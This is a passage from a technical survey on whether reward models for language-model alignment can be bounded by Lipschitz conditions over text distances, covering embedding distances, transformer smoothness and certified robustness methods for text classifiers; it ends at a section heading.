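Numbers cause similar trouble. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with a right and a wrong answer that differ only in a number. For a question about who owns over 15% of a company, one answer might give an investor a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. Averaged over 13 models and 18 number formats, the question's embedding was closer to that of the right answer 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For four-digit integers the average was exactly 50%.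 The best result for any model and format was 74%, on numbers such as 0.8. Similarity to the question is therefore a weak guide to which number is right, though the test does not directly measure the distance between the two answers.

We can estimate the constant directly from Frias's measurements. He tested a deployed safety check that compares an instruction with a rewritten version and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The check missed all 56 edits that broke the meaning. Their cosines ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997, while those of 15 faithful rewrites ranged from 0.869 to 0.993. If an edit reduces the true reward from 1 to 0, L_true is at least 1 divided by the distance between the two versions.

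| Edit that breaks the meaning | Cosine | Least L_true, using 1 − cosine | Least L_true, using Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least similar to the original | 0.832 | 6 | 1.7 |
| "Withhold" to "administer" | 0.9608 | 26 | 3.6 |
| Most similar to the original | 0.9997 | about 3,300 | about 41 |

With a constant of 26, the condition permits any reward for a text whose cosine similarity with the checked text is below about 0.96. Many of the faithful rewrites could be outside that range.

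These results depend on the embedding model. Frias's test sets are small, and when he compared reversals and paraphrases with the same word overlap, the two best models gave a randomly chosen paraphrase a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen reversal 79% to 90% of the time. Cao improved the handling of negation by giving more weight to some coordinates of the vectors, so the vectors already contain at least some information about negation. Better embeddings may well reduce the Lipschitz constant. But ranking 90% of these pairs correctly doesn't guarantee a small constant, because a single pair of very close texts with very different rewards is enough to make it large.

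Any true reward is Lipschitz with constant 1 if we define the distance between two texts as the absolute difference between their true rewards. But computing this distance requires knowing the true reward. A useful distance must track quality without access to the true reward, which is the same problem the reward model is supposed to solve.

### What a small constant would buy

If a suitable distance d exists and both constants are small, the Wasserstein distance W(π, π_ref) limits how much harm optimization can do. A coupling of π and π_ref is a joint distribution over pairs of responses (Y, Y′) in which Y has distribution π and Y′ has distribution π_ref, but the two may depend on each other. W is the smallest average of d(Y, Y′) over all couplings.

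Write e = r − r\* for the reward error, which is Lipschitz with constant at most L_model + L_true. For any coupling, the mean error under π minus the mean error under π_ref equals the average of e(Y) − e(Y′), and this is at most (L_model + L_true) times the average of d(Y, Y′). Choosing the best coupling gives

|E_π[e] − E_ref[e]| ≤ (L_model + L_true)·W(π, π_ref).

If d is a metric, a theorem called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality adds that W equals the largest difference in means that any function with Lipschitz constant 1 can have between the two policies. So the bound cannot be improved without knowing more about the error than its Lipschitz constant. Rearranging it gives a guarantee about quality:

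gain in true reward ≥ gain in score − (L_model + L_true)·W(π, π_ref).

This result would be valuable because it applies even to responses that the reference policy never produces, for which the KL divergence is infinite. It is also a reason to penalize W instead of the KL divergence during training. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) proposes such a penalty on the next token's probabilities, using an approximation because the exact distance takes too much computation for a large vocabulary. However, a small shift in these probabilities can lead to a very different response, so a small penalty at each token does not by itself make W small for whole responses.

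However, a cruder bound needs no smoothness. If both rewards lie between 0 and R, the error lies between −R and R, so its mean can change by at most 2R·TV. Here TV is the total variation distance, the smallest probability that Y and Y′ differ under any coupling. In edit distance, W is at least as large as TV because different texts are at least one edit apart. When both Lipschitz constants equal R, the Lipschitz bound is 2R·W, which is never better than the crude bound. If optimization changes every response, by 50 edits on average, the Lipschitz bound helps only if the average of L_model and L_true is below R/50. That condition fails if changing one digit can move the true reward from 0 to R, because L_true is then R.

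Embedding distance leads to a similar condition. Let d₀ be the distance between the two closest texts with true rewards 0 and R, so that L_true is at least R/d₀. If the reward model's constant is also at least R/d₀, the Lipschitz bound can fall below the trivial limit of 2R only when W is less than d₀. Frias's instructions "administer the drug" and "withhold the drug" are 0.28 apart in Euclidean distance. If the true reward is 0 for one and R for the other, the bound can improve on the trivial limit only when the optimized policy's responses are closer to the reference policy's, on average, than these two instructions are to each other.

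### What is Lipschitz in the published proofs

Several papers on alignment rely on Lipschitz conditions, but most of these conditions do not involve a distance between texts. One that does comes from Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*. They draw N responses and look for the policy over those responses that maximizes the mean score minus β·W, where the cost of moving probability from one response to another is 1 − cosine. According to their theorem, this policy is the best one for the worst possible true reward of the form r − βΔ, where Δ is any function that satisfies

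|Δ(y) − Δ(y′)| ≤ 1 − cosine(y, y′),

with the comparison always made relative to the reference policy. The Lipschitz function here is the reward error, and β is its constant. It takes the place of L_model + L_true in the bound above. This is weaker than requiring both rewards to be smooth, since a sharp reward model can have a smooth error if it is sharp in the right places.

The proof is mistaken because 1 − cosine is not a metric. In a metric, the direct distance between two points never exceeds the distance by way of a third. Take three responses A, B and C whose vectors lie in a plane at angles of 0, 30 and 60 degrees. The value of 1 − cosine is 0.5 between A and C, but only 0.134 between A and B and between B and C, or 0.268 in total. Since Δ must satisfy the condition on both short steps, its values at A and C can differ by at most 0.268. When all probability moves from A to C, the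 proof takes the largest such difference to be 0.5, so the penalty can be larger than the worst case it is meant to represent. The guarantee still holds as a lower bound on the worst case, but the chosen policy need not be the one with the best worst case. Using the Euclidean distance or the angle between the vectors would repair the theorem.

The condition also becomes stricter as more responses are added between A and C. With ten steps of 6 degrees instead of two of 30, the error at A and C could differ by at most 0.055. If there were responses at every angle in between, they would all need to have the same error.

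Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether real reward errors meet the condition. In their experiments, they drew 128 responses per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter language model, optimized against five reward models on three datasets, and used a sixth reward model as the judge. They tuned β to give good results, and in 11 of the 15 settings the best value was 0.05 or less. Since 1 − cosine is at most 2, meeting the condition with a β of 0.05 would require the errors of any two responses to differ by at most 0.1 in the reward model's own units. That seems unlikely for a learned reward model, although the units differ between models. The method covered by the theorem performed about as well as ordinary best-of-N, winning between 49.5% and 51.2% of comparisons with it. An earlier version, which always picks a single response and is not covered by the theorem, did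 better in some settings, winning up to 62%. A simple adjustment for length also did better in some settings, winning up to 55%. The experiments therefore give little support to the smoothness assumption.

In *Stackelberg Self-Annotation*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a Wasserstein distance between distributions of reward gaps. Each gap ξ is the winner's reward minus the loser's, using the reward implied by the policy, as in DPO. The log-probability that the winner wins, log σ(ξ), is Lipschitz in ξ with constant 1, which follows from calculus without any assumption about text. They let an adversary change the distribution of gaps by up to ε in Wasserstein distance, and prove that the regret, measured in this log-probability and not in the true reward, is at most 2ε. A one-word edit that changes the gap by 5 counts as a change of 5, so the theorem does not imply that similar texts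 have similar rewards.

When gaps can be any real number, the paper's formula for the worst case is the ordinary average of log σ(ξ) minus ε. Subtracting a constant doesn't change which policy is best, so the robust policy is the one ordinary DPO would find on the same data, even though the paper has a theorem that DPO can have much larger regret. The adversary can affect training only because the practical algorithm bounds the gaps and approximates the loss with straight lines.

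Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, also guard against changes in the data, but in their work the training loss is Lipschitz in the policy's parameters. They train the policy so that the change in the log-probability ratio of two responses, divided by a step size η, matches the difference in their rewards, and the loss is the square of the mismatch. They assume log-linear policies with parameters of length at most B, linear rewards with weights of length at most F, and features of length at most 1. The mismatch is then at most K = 4B/η + 2F, and the loss has Lipschitz constant 4K/η. This lets them replace the continuous set of parameters with a finite grid and show that the estimated parameters are close to those that unlimited data would give. For d parameters and n samples, the squared distance between the two is of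 order d/n, up to logarithmic factors and under further conditions.

The paper's definition of the Wasserstein distance uses a distance between texts, but it leaves the choice open and even allows different texts to be at distance zero. The practical algorithm replaces the adversary with a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the data. The loss has no gradient with respect to discrete tokens, so the penalty requires a continuous representation, such as token embeddings, and the resulting robustness depends on that representation.

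Other recent papers assume or prove that still other functions are smooth. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) shows that a training loss changes little between two policies if their log-probabilities are close for every response. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that a policy changes smoothly with a setting for risk, and uses the range of the scores to bound how much the setting changes their distribution. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a bound that is Lipschitz in the reward function itself, in which optimizing a reward model instead of the true reward changes the resulting mean true reward by at most a constant times the root-mean-square reward error under the reference policy. All three results would hold even if changing a comma reversed the reward model's score.

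### How many responses people would have to check

If the reward error is Lipschitz, people could in principle check a reward model completely by judging a set of responses chosen so that every possible response lies within some distance ρ of one in the set. The reward error of any response would then be within (L_model + L_true)·ρ of a measured error. However, the set would have to contain too many responses for people to judge.

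With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible responses of exactly 100 tokens. A Hamming ball of radius 10 around one of them contains the sum of C(100, k)·99,999^k texts for k from 0 to 10, where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of 100. This is about 1.7 × 10^63, nearly all of it from k = 10, so covering all the texts takes at least 10^500 / (1.7 × 10^63), or about 6 × 10^436, balls. Edit distance helps little, because there are at most about 22 million ways to make each edit. Ten edits therefore reach fewer than 10^74 texts, and covering the space still takes at least 10^426 balls. The 200,000 responses in a dataset of 100,000 comparisons could cover the space only with Hamming balls of radius at least 99, where up to 99 of the 100 tokens can differ.

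Nearly all of these texts are gibberish, and natural text fills only a tiny part of the space, but that part is still large. If there were on average only ten plausible choices for each token, there would be 10^100 natural texts of this length. Covering them would take at least 6 × 10^36 balls, even if every text in every ball were natural. If the ten choices at each position did not depend on the other tokens, a ball would contain only about 6 × 10^22 natural texts, and the number of balls would rise to about 10^77.

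The reply is more plausible for sentence embeddings, since natural texts might vary in only a few important directions. If the embeddings of natural responses fill a ball of radius 1 in k dimensions, a comparison of volumes shows that covering it takes at least (1/0.14)^k balls of radius 0.14, half the distance between the two drug instructions. So 200,000 balls can be enough only if k is 6 or less, while sentence embeddings typically have hundreds of coordinates. The true reward also depends on the prompt, so those six dimensions would have to cover the variation in both prompts and responses.

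The reply works only if a feasible number of balls covers the natural responses and the reward error varies little within each ball. The second condition looks harder to show, because both versions of the drug instruction are fluent English, so excluding gibberish does not remove the pairs that make the constant large. The optimized policy would also have to stay within natural text, which a Lipschitz condition does not ensure.

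## How sharply transformers can respond to their inputs

A reward model's architecture might ensure the small Lipschitz constant that people cannot establish by checking texts. Most reward models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and updates the vectors in a series of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which mixes information from different tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. In a reward model, a final linear map usually turns the last token's vector into the score. The steps after the embedding are all functions of real-valued vectors, so their composition may have a Lipschitz constant in token-embedding distance.

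### Why attention has no global constant

Attention computes a weighted average of the tokens' vectors for each position, and the weights depend on dot products between the vectors. In the simplest case each token is a single number. The output at position i is then

f_i = Σ_j P_ij·x_j, with P_ij proportional to exp(a·x_i·x_j),

where a is a learned constant and the weights P_ij sum to one over j.

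Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that this function has no finite Lipschitz constant. Their proof uses the case x_i = 0, where all N weights are equal and the derivative of f_i with respect to x_i is 1/N + a·Var(x). Var(x) is the variance of the N inputs, which can be arbitrarily large, so the derivative has no upper limit. For example, with a = 1 and three tokens at 0, 100 and −100, the output at the first position is 0. Moving the first token to 0.01 raises that output to 57.5, because the second token then gets about seven times the weight of the third.

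Attention is so steep because the size of x_j enters twice. It multiplies the change in x_i to give the change in the dot product, and it multiplies the resulting change in the weight. The softmax function, which turns the dot products into weights, is not the cause. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that its constant is 1/2 and measured values up to 0.4999 on attention scores from GPT-2, an early language model. Kim and colleagues proposed computing the weights from squared distances instead of dot products. With one further restriction on the weight matrices, this version has a finite constant for inputs of any size, although their bound grows slightly faster than the square root of the text's length.

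### Bounded inputs and long texts

A vocabulary is finite, so its token vectors have a maximum length. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, point out that assuming bounded inputs is therefore a mild restriction in practice. Normalization layers, which rescale each vector, also limit what enters the attention blocks deeper in the network. With bounded inputs, a transformer always has some Lipschitz constant. That is enough for certain proofs, such as one in *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026), which argues layer by layer that a transformer is Lipschitz without calculating the constant, but a bound on the harm from reward error requires the constant's value.

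Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, calculated one for a single attention head. If n token vectors have length at most b, the constant of masked attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, is at most

√3·‖V‖·√(‖A‖²·b⁴·(n + 1) + n).

Here A is the matrix in the dot products, V is the matrix applied to the averaged vectors, and ‖·‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Measurements by Castin and colleagues imply that ‖A‖b² is at least about 100 in GPT-2 and in BERT, another early transformer. With ‖A‖b² = 100, ‖V‖ = 1 and n = 1,000, the bound for one head in one layer is about 5,500.

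The growth with √n arises because one token can affect every output. If every token attends only to the first one, moving the first token's vector by a small distance moves all n outputs by that distance, so the Euclidean length of the combined change is √n times as large. Castin and colleagues proved that, for unmasked attention, some inputs produce growth of this order at any realistic text length.

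They also measured the local Lipschitz constant, which measures how strongly the output responds to very small changes around one input. In BERT, on passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland*, it grew roughly as n^(1/4) with passage length n, so a passage 16 times as long was about twice as sensitive. On inputs constructed to be difficult, with vectors of realistic size, it grew as √n. In pretrained GPT-2, it sometimes grew faster than √n on real text, apparently because longer passages had larger vectors after normalization. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) derives a tighter local bound that depends on how each token spreads its attention, and a training penalty that lowers the bound. But a local constant applies only very close to one input, and even the nearest other text may lie well outside that region.

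### Training with a limit on the constant

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried to keep the Lipschitz constant of the whole network small throughout training. They limited the spectral norm of each weight matrix after every training step. They also replaced the residual connections of a standard transformer, which add each block's output to its input, with a weighted average that gives the output weight 1/N and the input the remaining weight, where N is the number of layers. They removed layer normalization, reduced the dot products in attention, and used an activation function whose slope never exceeds 1.

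They trained models with 145 million parameters to predict the next token of internet text and calculated an upper bound on each model's Lipschitz constant from its weights. For comparison, they included LipsFormer, an earlier design. LipsFormer replaces each component of a transformer with a Lipschitz counterpart, according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field. Unlike the new models, it does not limit the weights during training.

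| Model | Upper bound on constant | Next-token accuracy | Training tokens | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | none | 39.4% | 0.7 billion | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | 10^130 | 30.1% | 0.7 billion | 61 |
| Norm limit 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion | 14 |
| Norm limit 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% | 0.7 billion | 292 |
| Norm limit 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% | 2.8 billion | 160 |

The strictest model was only slightly more than half as accurate as the baseline. Matching the baseline required an upper bound of 10^264 and four times as much training text. The limits did help keep training stable, since the same architecture diverged without them. A much smaller model trained on Shakespeare, with a bound below 2, reached a lower loss than a published baseline (1.29 against 1.47), though Newhouse and colleagues warn that this baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

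### How the bound reaches 10^264

If one function has Lipschitz constant L₁ and the next has L₂, applying both gives a constant of at most L₁L₂. A standard residual connection around a block with constant L has a constant of at most 1 + L. If every block has constant 1, each one can therefore double the bound. With 32 layers of two blocks each, the bound is 2^64, or about 2 × 10^19.

The weighted average of Newhouse and colleagues prevents this growth as long as every block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. But an MLP with two matrices of norm 16 can have a constant of 256. In a 12-layer model, the weighted average would reduce this to 11/12 + 256/12, or about 22 per layer, which multiplies to about 10^16 over all 12 layers. Attention makes the product grow even faster, because its bound increases with the size of its inputs, and the bound on that size also multiplies from layer to layer.

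Normalization would add further large factors. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (Pethick, 2026) gives the Lipschitz constant of RMSNorm, a common normalization layer, as g/√ε, where g is a learned gain and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. With g = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the constant is 1,000, although the layer is that steep only for vectors close to zero.

The network may be far less steep than its bound of 10^264, because multiplying the layers' bounds assumes that each layer receives exactly the change it stretches most. Suppose one layer stretches vectors tenfold horizontally and shrinks them tenfold vertically, and the next does the reverse. Together they leave every vector unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product of their bounds is 100. Twelve such pairs would also leave every vector unchanged, but their bound would be 10^24.

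Newhouse and colleagues note that the small activations in the table also suggest the model operates far from the worst case. A function with small outputs can still be steep, however. For a reward model scoring texts of equal length, dividing the range of the scores by the smallest gap between token vectors gives a far better bound. If scores lie between 0 and 10 and token vectors are at least 0.1 apart, this bound is 100. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard, so a proof usually has to rely on an upper bound, even if it is loose.

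### Attempts to narrow the gap

Pethick found a way to stop the bound from growing with depth in models that apply the same block many times. Many of these models feed the encoded input u back in at every repetition. The state z then follows

z_(k+1) = βu + (1 − β)·T(z_k),

where T is the repeated block and β is between 0 and 1. If T has a constant L between 1 and 1/(1 − β), changing both u and the initial state by at most some distance never changes a later state by more than β/(1 − (1 − β)L) times that distance. For β = 1/2 and L = 1.5, this factor is 2 after any number of repetitions. Applying T alone 50 times would give a bound of about 6 × 10^8.

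The block T still needs a small constant. Pethick derived suitable limits on its weights and used a form of attention in which the weights each token gives and the weights it receives both sum to one, so mixing tokens does not amplify changes. The tests of certified robustness used a synthetic task with ten classes. At 70% accuracy, limiting the length of each matrix row as well as the spectral norm increased the typical certified radius, the distance within which the predicted class provably cannot change, by a factor of 1.2. This gain is modest, and the task is much simpler than language. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reports no known transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and describes Lipschitz transformers as more useful for stabilizing training than for certification.

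### Expressiveness or training

A theorem in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) is evidence against the idea that accuracy is lost because transformers with small Lipschitz constants cannot represent the functions that language requires. The paper treats the input as one token of interest plus a context, which it represents as a probability distribution over token vectors. The theorem covers any function that outputs a single number and has constant 1 in the token of interest and constant C in the context, with changes in the context measured in Wasserstein distance. On a bounded set of inputs, some transformer of the paper's design obeys the same two limits and approximates the function as closely as desired. The restriction to single-number outputs matters little for reward models, which produce only a score.

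The theorem has two limitations in this setting. First, although it allows any constant C, the C needed for a reward that depends on one "not" grows with the length of the text. In a context of n tokens, each token carries 1/n of the probability, so replacing one moves the distribution by at most D/n, where D is the distance between the old and new vectors. If replacing one token other than the token of interest changes the true reward by 1, then C must be at least n/D. Second, the theorem requires the whole network to be Lipschitz but doesn't limit the norms of its first and last linear maps, so the network it guarantees may have a small true Lipschitz constant and a huge layer-by-layer bound.

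The distance that Newhouse and colleagues used is another reason to doubt that a constant of 10 is too small for language. They measured the change at each token position by the root mean square (RMS) of its coordinates and took the largest value over all positions. Their token vectors have an RMS of at most 1, so two unrelated ones are typically about 1.4 apart. With a constant of 10, replacing one token can therefore change the next-token scores by an RMS of about 14, more than enough to reverse a prediction. Some function with this constant could probably predict internet text with accuracy well above 21%. The low accuracy is more likely because limiting every matrix separately excludes most such functions, or because training fails to find the good ones. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

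### From vectors to texts

The same calculation shows that this distance gives only a weak guarantee about texts. Any two token vectors with an RMS of at most 1 are at most 2 apart, so any two texts of equal length are also at most 2 apart under this distance. A typical one-token replacement moves a text by 1.4. The certificate for the strictest model therefore allows such a replacement to have 70% of the largest effect it allows for rewriting the entire text.

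The Euclidean token-embedding distance separates small edits from large ones better because it adds up the changes over positions. Replacing one token in 100 moves the text about a tenth as far as replacing them all. However, as with Hamming distance, inserting a word at the beginning can move the text almost as far as a complete rewrite.

Under either distance, the underlying difficulty is that token vectors are separate points. Continuity limits how much the score changes when the input moves a little, but no text lies a little way from another. The nearest ones are a fixed distance apart, and the reward model can change by any amount between them if it is steep enough. In fact, any scores at all are compatible with a Lipschitz function on the whole embedding space. Let r(y) be arbitrary scores between 0 and R for texts of a given length, let v(y) be the joined token vectors of text y,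 and let δ be the smallest distance between two texts. Define

s(z) = min over y of [r(y) + (R/δ)·‖z − v(y)‖].

Each expression in the brackets has Lipschitz constant R/δ as a function of z, so their minimum does too. When z is the vector of a text y₀, the expression for y₀ equals r(y₀) and the expression for any other text is at least R, so s gives y₀ its original score. Even random scores therefore extend to a continuous reward model. A Lipschitz bound on a reward model restricts the scores of neighbouring texts only if it is below R/δ, just as a bound in edit distance does so only if it is below R.

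A useful bound would have to be much smaller than that. Suppose scores range over 10 points and one substitution can change them by at most half a point, a twentieth of that range. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model could then assign a probability of at most 62% to a correct answer being preferred over the same answer with one wrong digit.

Pretrained transformers seem to preserve such differences. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) compared the last token's vector across large samples of prompts in models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen families. No two different prompts produced the same vector at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a few did at 4 bits. Among the pairs that the models separated least, the distance per differing token shrank as the prompts got longer. These results suggest that the last vector usually retains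 enough information for a reward model to score two neighbouring texts differently. However, they concern the smallest response to an edit, and a guarantee needs a limit on the largest. A more direct approach is to bound the effect of a token edit, as researchers have done for some convolutional text classifiers.

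## What can be certified for models that read text

For text, the certified radius is usually a number of edits that provably cannot change a classifier's prediction. Researchers report verified accuracy at k edits, the share of test texts that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least k. Nearly all of this work concerns classifiers, but some of the methods carry over to a reward model's score.

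### Intervals around synonyms

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces each number inside a network with an interval that is certain to contain it. If x₁ lies between 1 and 2, and x₂ between 0 and 3, then 2x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 4. The ReLU activation, which turns negative numbers into zero, narrows this to between 0 and 4. Applying such rules layer by layer gives an interval for the margin, which is the predicted class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. If the whole interval is positive, no input within the original intervals can change the prediction. The computed intervals are always valid but often wider than necessary, because the rules treat quantities as if they varied independently. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, the rules put x − x between −1 and 1, although it is always 0.

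To apply IBP to text, researchers draw a box around each word's vector and those of its synonyms. If each word in a 100-word text has four synonyms, one calculation covers 5^100 texts, or about 10^70.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) fails when any token may change, as Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) explain in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*. A box limits each coordinate separately, so it cannot express the condition that only one position changes. If one token, anywhere in the text, may become any other, the box at every position has to contain the whole vocabulary. Together the boxes then contain every text of that length, so IBP could certify only a model that gives all of them the same class. IBP also cannot handle insertions and deletions, because it needs inputs of fixed length.

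One way around this is to run the first layers on every edited text and form intervals afterwards. But a single character edit can turn an article in AG-News, a dataset of news sorted into four topics, into any of as many as 85,686 different texts. Running the first layers on all of them takes about as much computation as running the whole classifier on each.

Synonym lists have an advantage for reward models because replacing a word with a true synonym should not change the true reward. However, a policy in training can produce any text, and a certificate for synonym substitutions covers only a tiny part of those texts.

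### Layer-by-layer constants in edit distance

Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoid enumerating edits by calculating a Lipschitz constant with respect to character-level edit distance. Their method, LipsLev, covers convolutional classifiers. These classifiers turn each character into a vector, apply the same small set of weights to every window of q neighbouring characters, add up the results, and compute class scores from the sum.

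Edit distance applies only to sequences of characters, but the layers inside the network produce sequences of vectors. LipsLev therefore uses the ERP distance (edit distance with real penalty). The penalty for replacing vector a with vector b is ‖a − b‖, and the penalty for inserting or deleting a vector is its norm. The distance between two sequences is the smallest total penalty of any series of edits that turns one into the other.

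One character edit then moves the sequence of character vectors by at most M(E), the larger of the greatest vector length and the greatest distance between two vectors. Each vector takes part in q windows and meets a different weight matrix K_i in each, so the convolution multiplies the distance by at most the sum of the q norms ‖K_i‖. ReLU never increases it. For a network with one convolutional layer, the margin between classes a and b therefore changes per edit by at most

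G = ‖w_a − w_b‖ · (‖K₁‖ + … + ‖K_q‖) · M(E),

where w_a and w_b are the final weights for the two classes. The certified radius is the margin divided by G, rounded down. With G = 1, a margin of 2.3 certifies two edits. Unlike the bound for attention, G does not grow with the length of the text, because a character affects only the windows that contain it.

Ordinary training makes G too large to be useful. On SST-2, a dataset of short film reviews labelled positive or negative, a normally trained model reached 87.2% accuracy, but its G was 129 and LipsLev could certify none of its predictions. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer by its own constant during training, which keeps G at 1 or less. For each dataset, the table shows the version of the model with the highest verified accuracy at one edit.

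| Dataset | Accuracy | Withstands every single edit (tested one by one) | Verified, 1 edit | Verified, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.80% | 62.07% | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 | 69.69% | 45.22% | 18.69% | 1.83% |
| Fake-News | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 75.33% |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 74.57% | 67.43% | 31.37% | 5.90% |

On AG-News, 62% of predictions were correct and stayed correct under every possible one-character edit, but LipsLev could prove this for only 39% because its bound is loose. LipsLev took about a hundredth of a second per text, while testing every edit took 29 seconds. The good results on Fake-News come from only 50 articles.

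The theorem also applies to the score of a convolutional reward model with a single final weight vector w. Replacing ‖w_a − w_b‖ with ‖w‖ gives the model's Lipschitz constant in edit distance. But these experiments used a single convolutional layer, and real reward models are transformers. Attention has no global Lipschitz constant, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues identify the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, as another obstacle. Changing one character can alter how the tokenizer divides the surrounding text, so a certificate for characters would also need a bound on that effect.

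### Deleting most of the text

Randomized smoothing can certify any model, including a transformer, because it uses only the model's outputs. It applies the model to many randomly altered copies of the input and combines the results. In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) found that random deletion alone protects against insertions, deletions and substitutions.

1. Delete each token independently with probability p and give the remaining tokens to an ordinary classifier, which has been trained on texts with deletions.
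2. Repeat this many times and predict the class that comes up most often.
3. Draw a fresh set of deletions, count how often that class comes up, and calculate a lower confidence limit μ for its probability.
4. Certify k edits, where k is the largest whole number for which μ − 1 + p^k is at least 1/2.

The last step works because two texts that are k edits apart share every token the edits don't touch. With probability p^k, the deletions remove every token that differs, leaving the classifier the same input for both texts. The edits can therefore lower the winning class's probability by at most 1 − p^k. Since μ is estimated from samples, the certificate holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%.

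For p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, the certificate covers five edits. Even a unanimous vote would certify only six, because 0.9^7 is less than 1/2. Certifying more edits requires deleting more of the text.

Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on malware detection, where the tokens are the bytes of a program file. On one of their two datasets, deleting 99.5% of the bytes reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 96.5%, and certified accuracy at 128 byte edits was 91%. The median radius was 137 bytes, and the maximum possible at p = 0.995 is 138. So for at least half of the files, the detector almost always gave the same answer when it saw only one byte in 200, which is possible only if the evidence is spread throughout the file. On the other dataset, deleting 99% of the bytes already reduced accuracy to 86.9%.

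*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to more than two classes and applied it to English text. It used the transformer RoBERTa as the classifier and counted edits in words. Each prediction took 1,000 samples, and each certificate took another 4,000. The deletion rate alone determines the largest possible radius in the table.

| Dataset | Average words | Words deleted | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Median radius | Largest possible radius |
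|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38 | 80% | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 | 3 |
| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 | 6 |
| Spam-assassin (spam) | 228 | 90% | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 90% | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews (unreliable news) | 385 | 95% | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 | 13 |

Spam remains recognizable when nine words in ten are missing. Missing words hurt classification more for film reviews of the same length. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because single words such as "not" matter more for sentiment.

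Longer texts tolerate more deletion, so using one deletion rate for all lengths gives a smaller certified radius than is possible. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) lets the rate depend on the length. This complicates the proof, because inserting a word changes the deletion rate for all the other words. Even when the inserted word is deleted, the remaining words no longer have the same distribution. AdaptDel bounds the effect by finding the worst classifier consistent with the observed vote, which is a version of the knapsack problem, where one chooses items by weight and value. The median number of texts that a certificate covers rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In the CERT-ED results, each additional edit multiplies the number of texts by one million to ten million, so 30 orders of magnitude correspond to four or five more words.

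### Clustering and cheaper certificates

Deletion leaves fragments that a general-purpose language model may misread. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces random words with synonyms to keep the altered texts readable. A language model first reduces the input to its most important words. CluCERT then makes 1,000 altered versions, groups them by meaning, keeps only the largest group, and takes a vote on the versions in it. With ChatGPT-3.5, the average certified radius was 3.51 words on AG-News, 1.58 on SST-2 and 1.16 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. An older method that masks words reached 2.78, 1.24 and 0.80.

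These radii are better treated as estimates than as proven bounds. They count changes to the shortened text, and one edit to the original could lead the language model to keep different words. The theorem includes a factor for the worst case over all edited texts, but in practice Wang and colleagues replace it with a value that holds only under an independence assumption. The proof also requires that what replaces a hidden word not depend on that word. A blank meets this condition, but the synonym that then fills the blank does not. Finally, the reported radii use the vote after grouping, which the theorem does not cover.

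Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduce the computation that smoothing requires. They run a full certificate only on a small calibration set of unlabelled inputs and use the results to tune a faster test for new inputs. The test randomly alters the input once and approves the prediction if the model's score for it exceeds a threshold. Certification then takes one run of the model instead of about 2,000, plus 50 runs to choose the class.

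In exchange, the guarantee holds only on average across future inputs. At most 5% of them may be cases where an attacker has changed the prediction and the test still approves it. On AG-News with one inserted word, the full certificate covered 89.3% of texts and the test approved 70.7%. With five inserted words, the figures were 14.6% and 4.5%.

An average guarantee suits a spam filter better than it suits RLHF. Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that inputs, before any attack, come from the same distribution as the calibration set. But a policy in training keeps shifting the distribution of responses towards whatever scores well, so wrongly approved responses become more common if they score well. Recalibrating on recent inputs, which Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest for gradual shifts, would help only if it kept pace with training.

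### Smoothing a reward model's score

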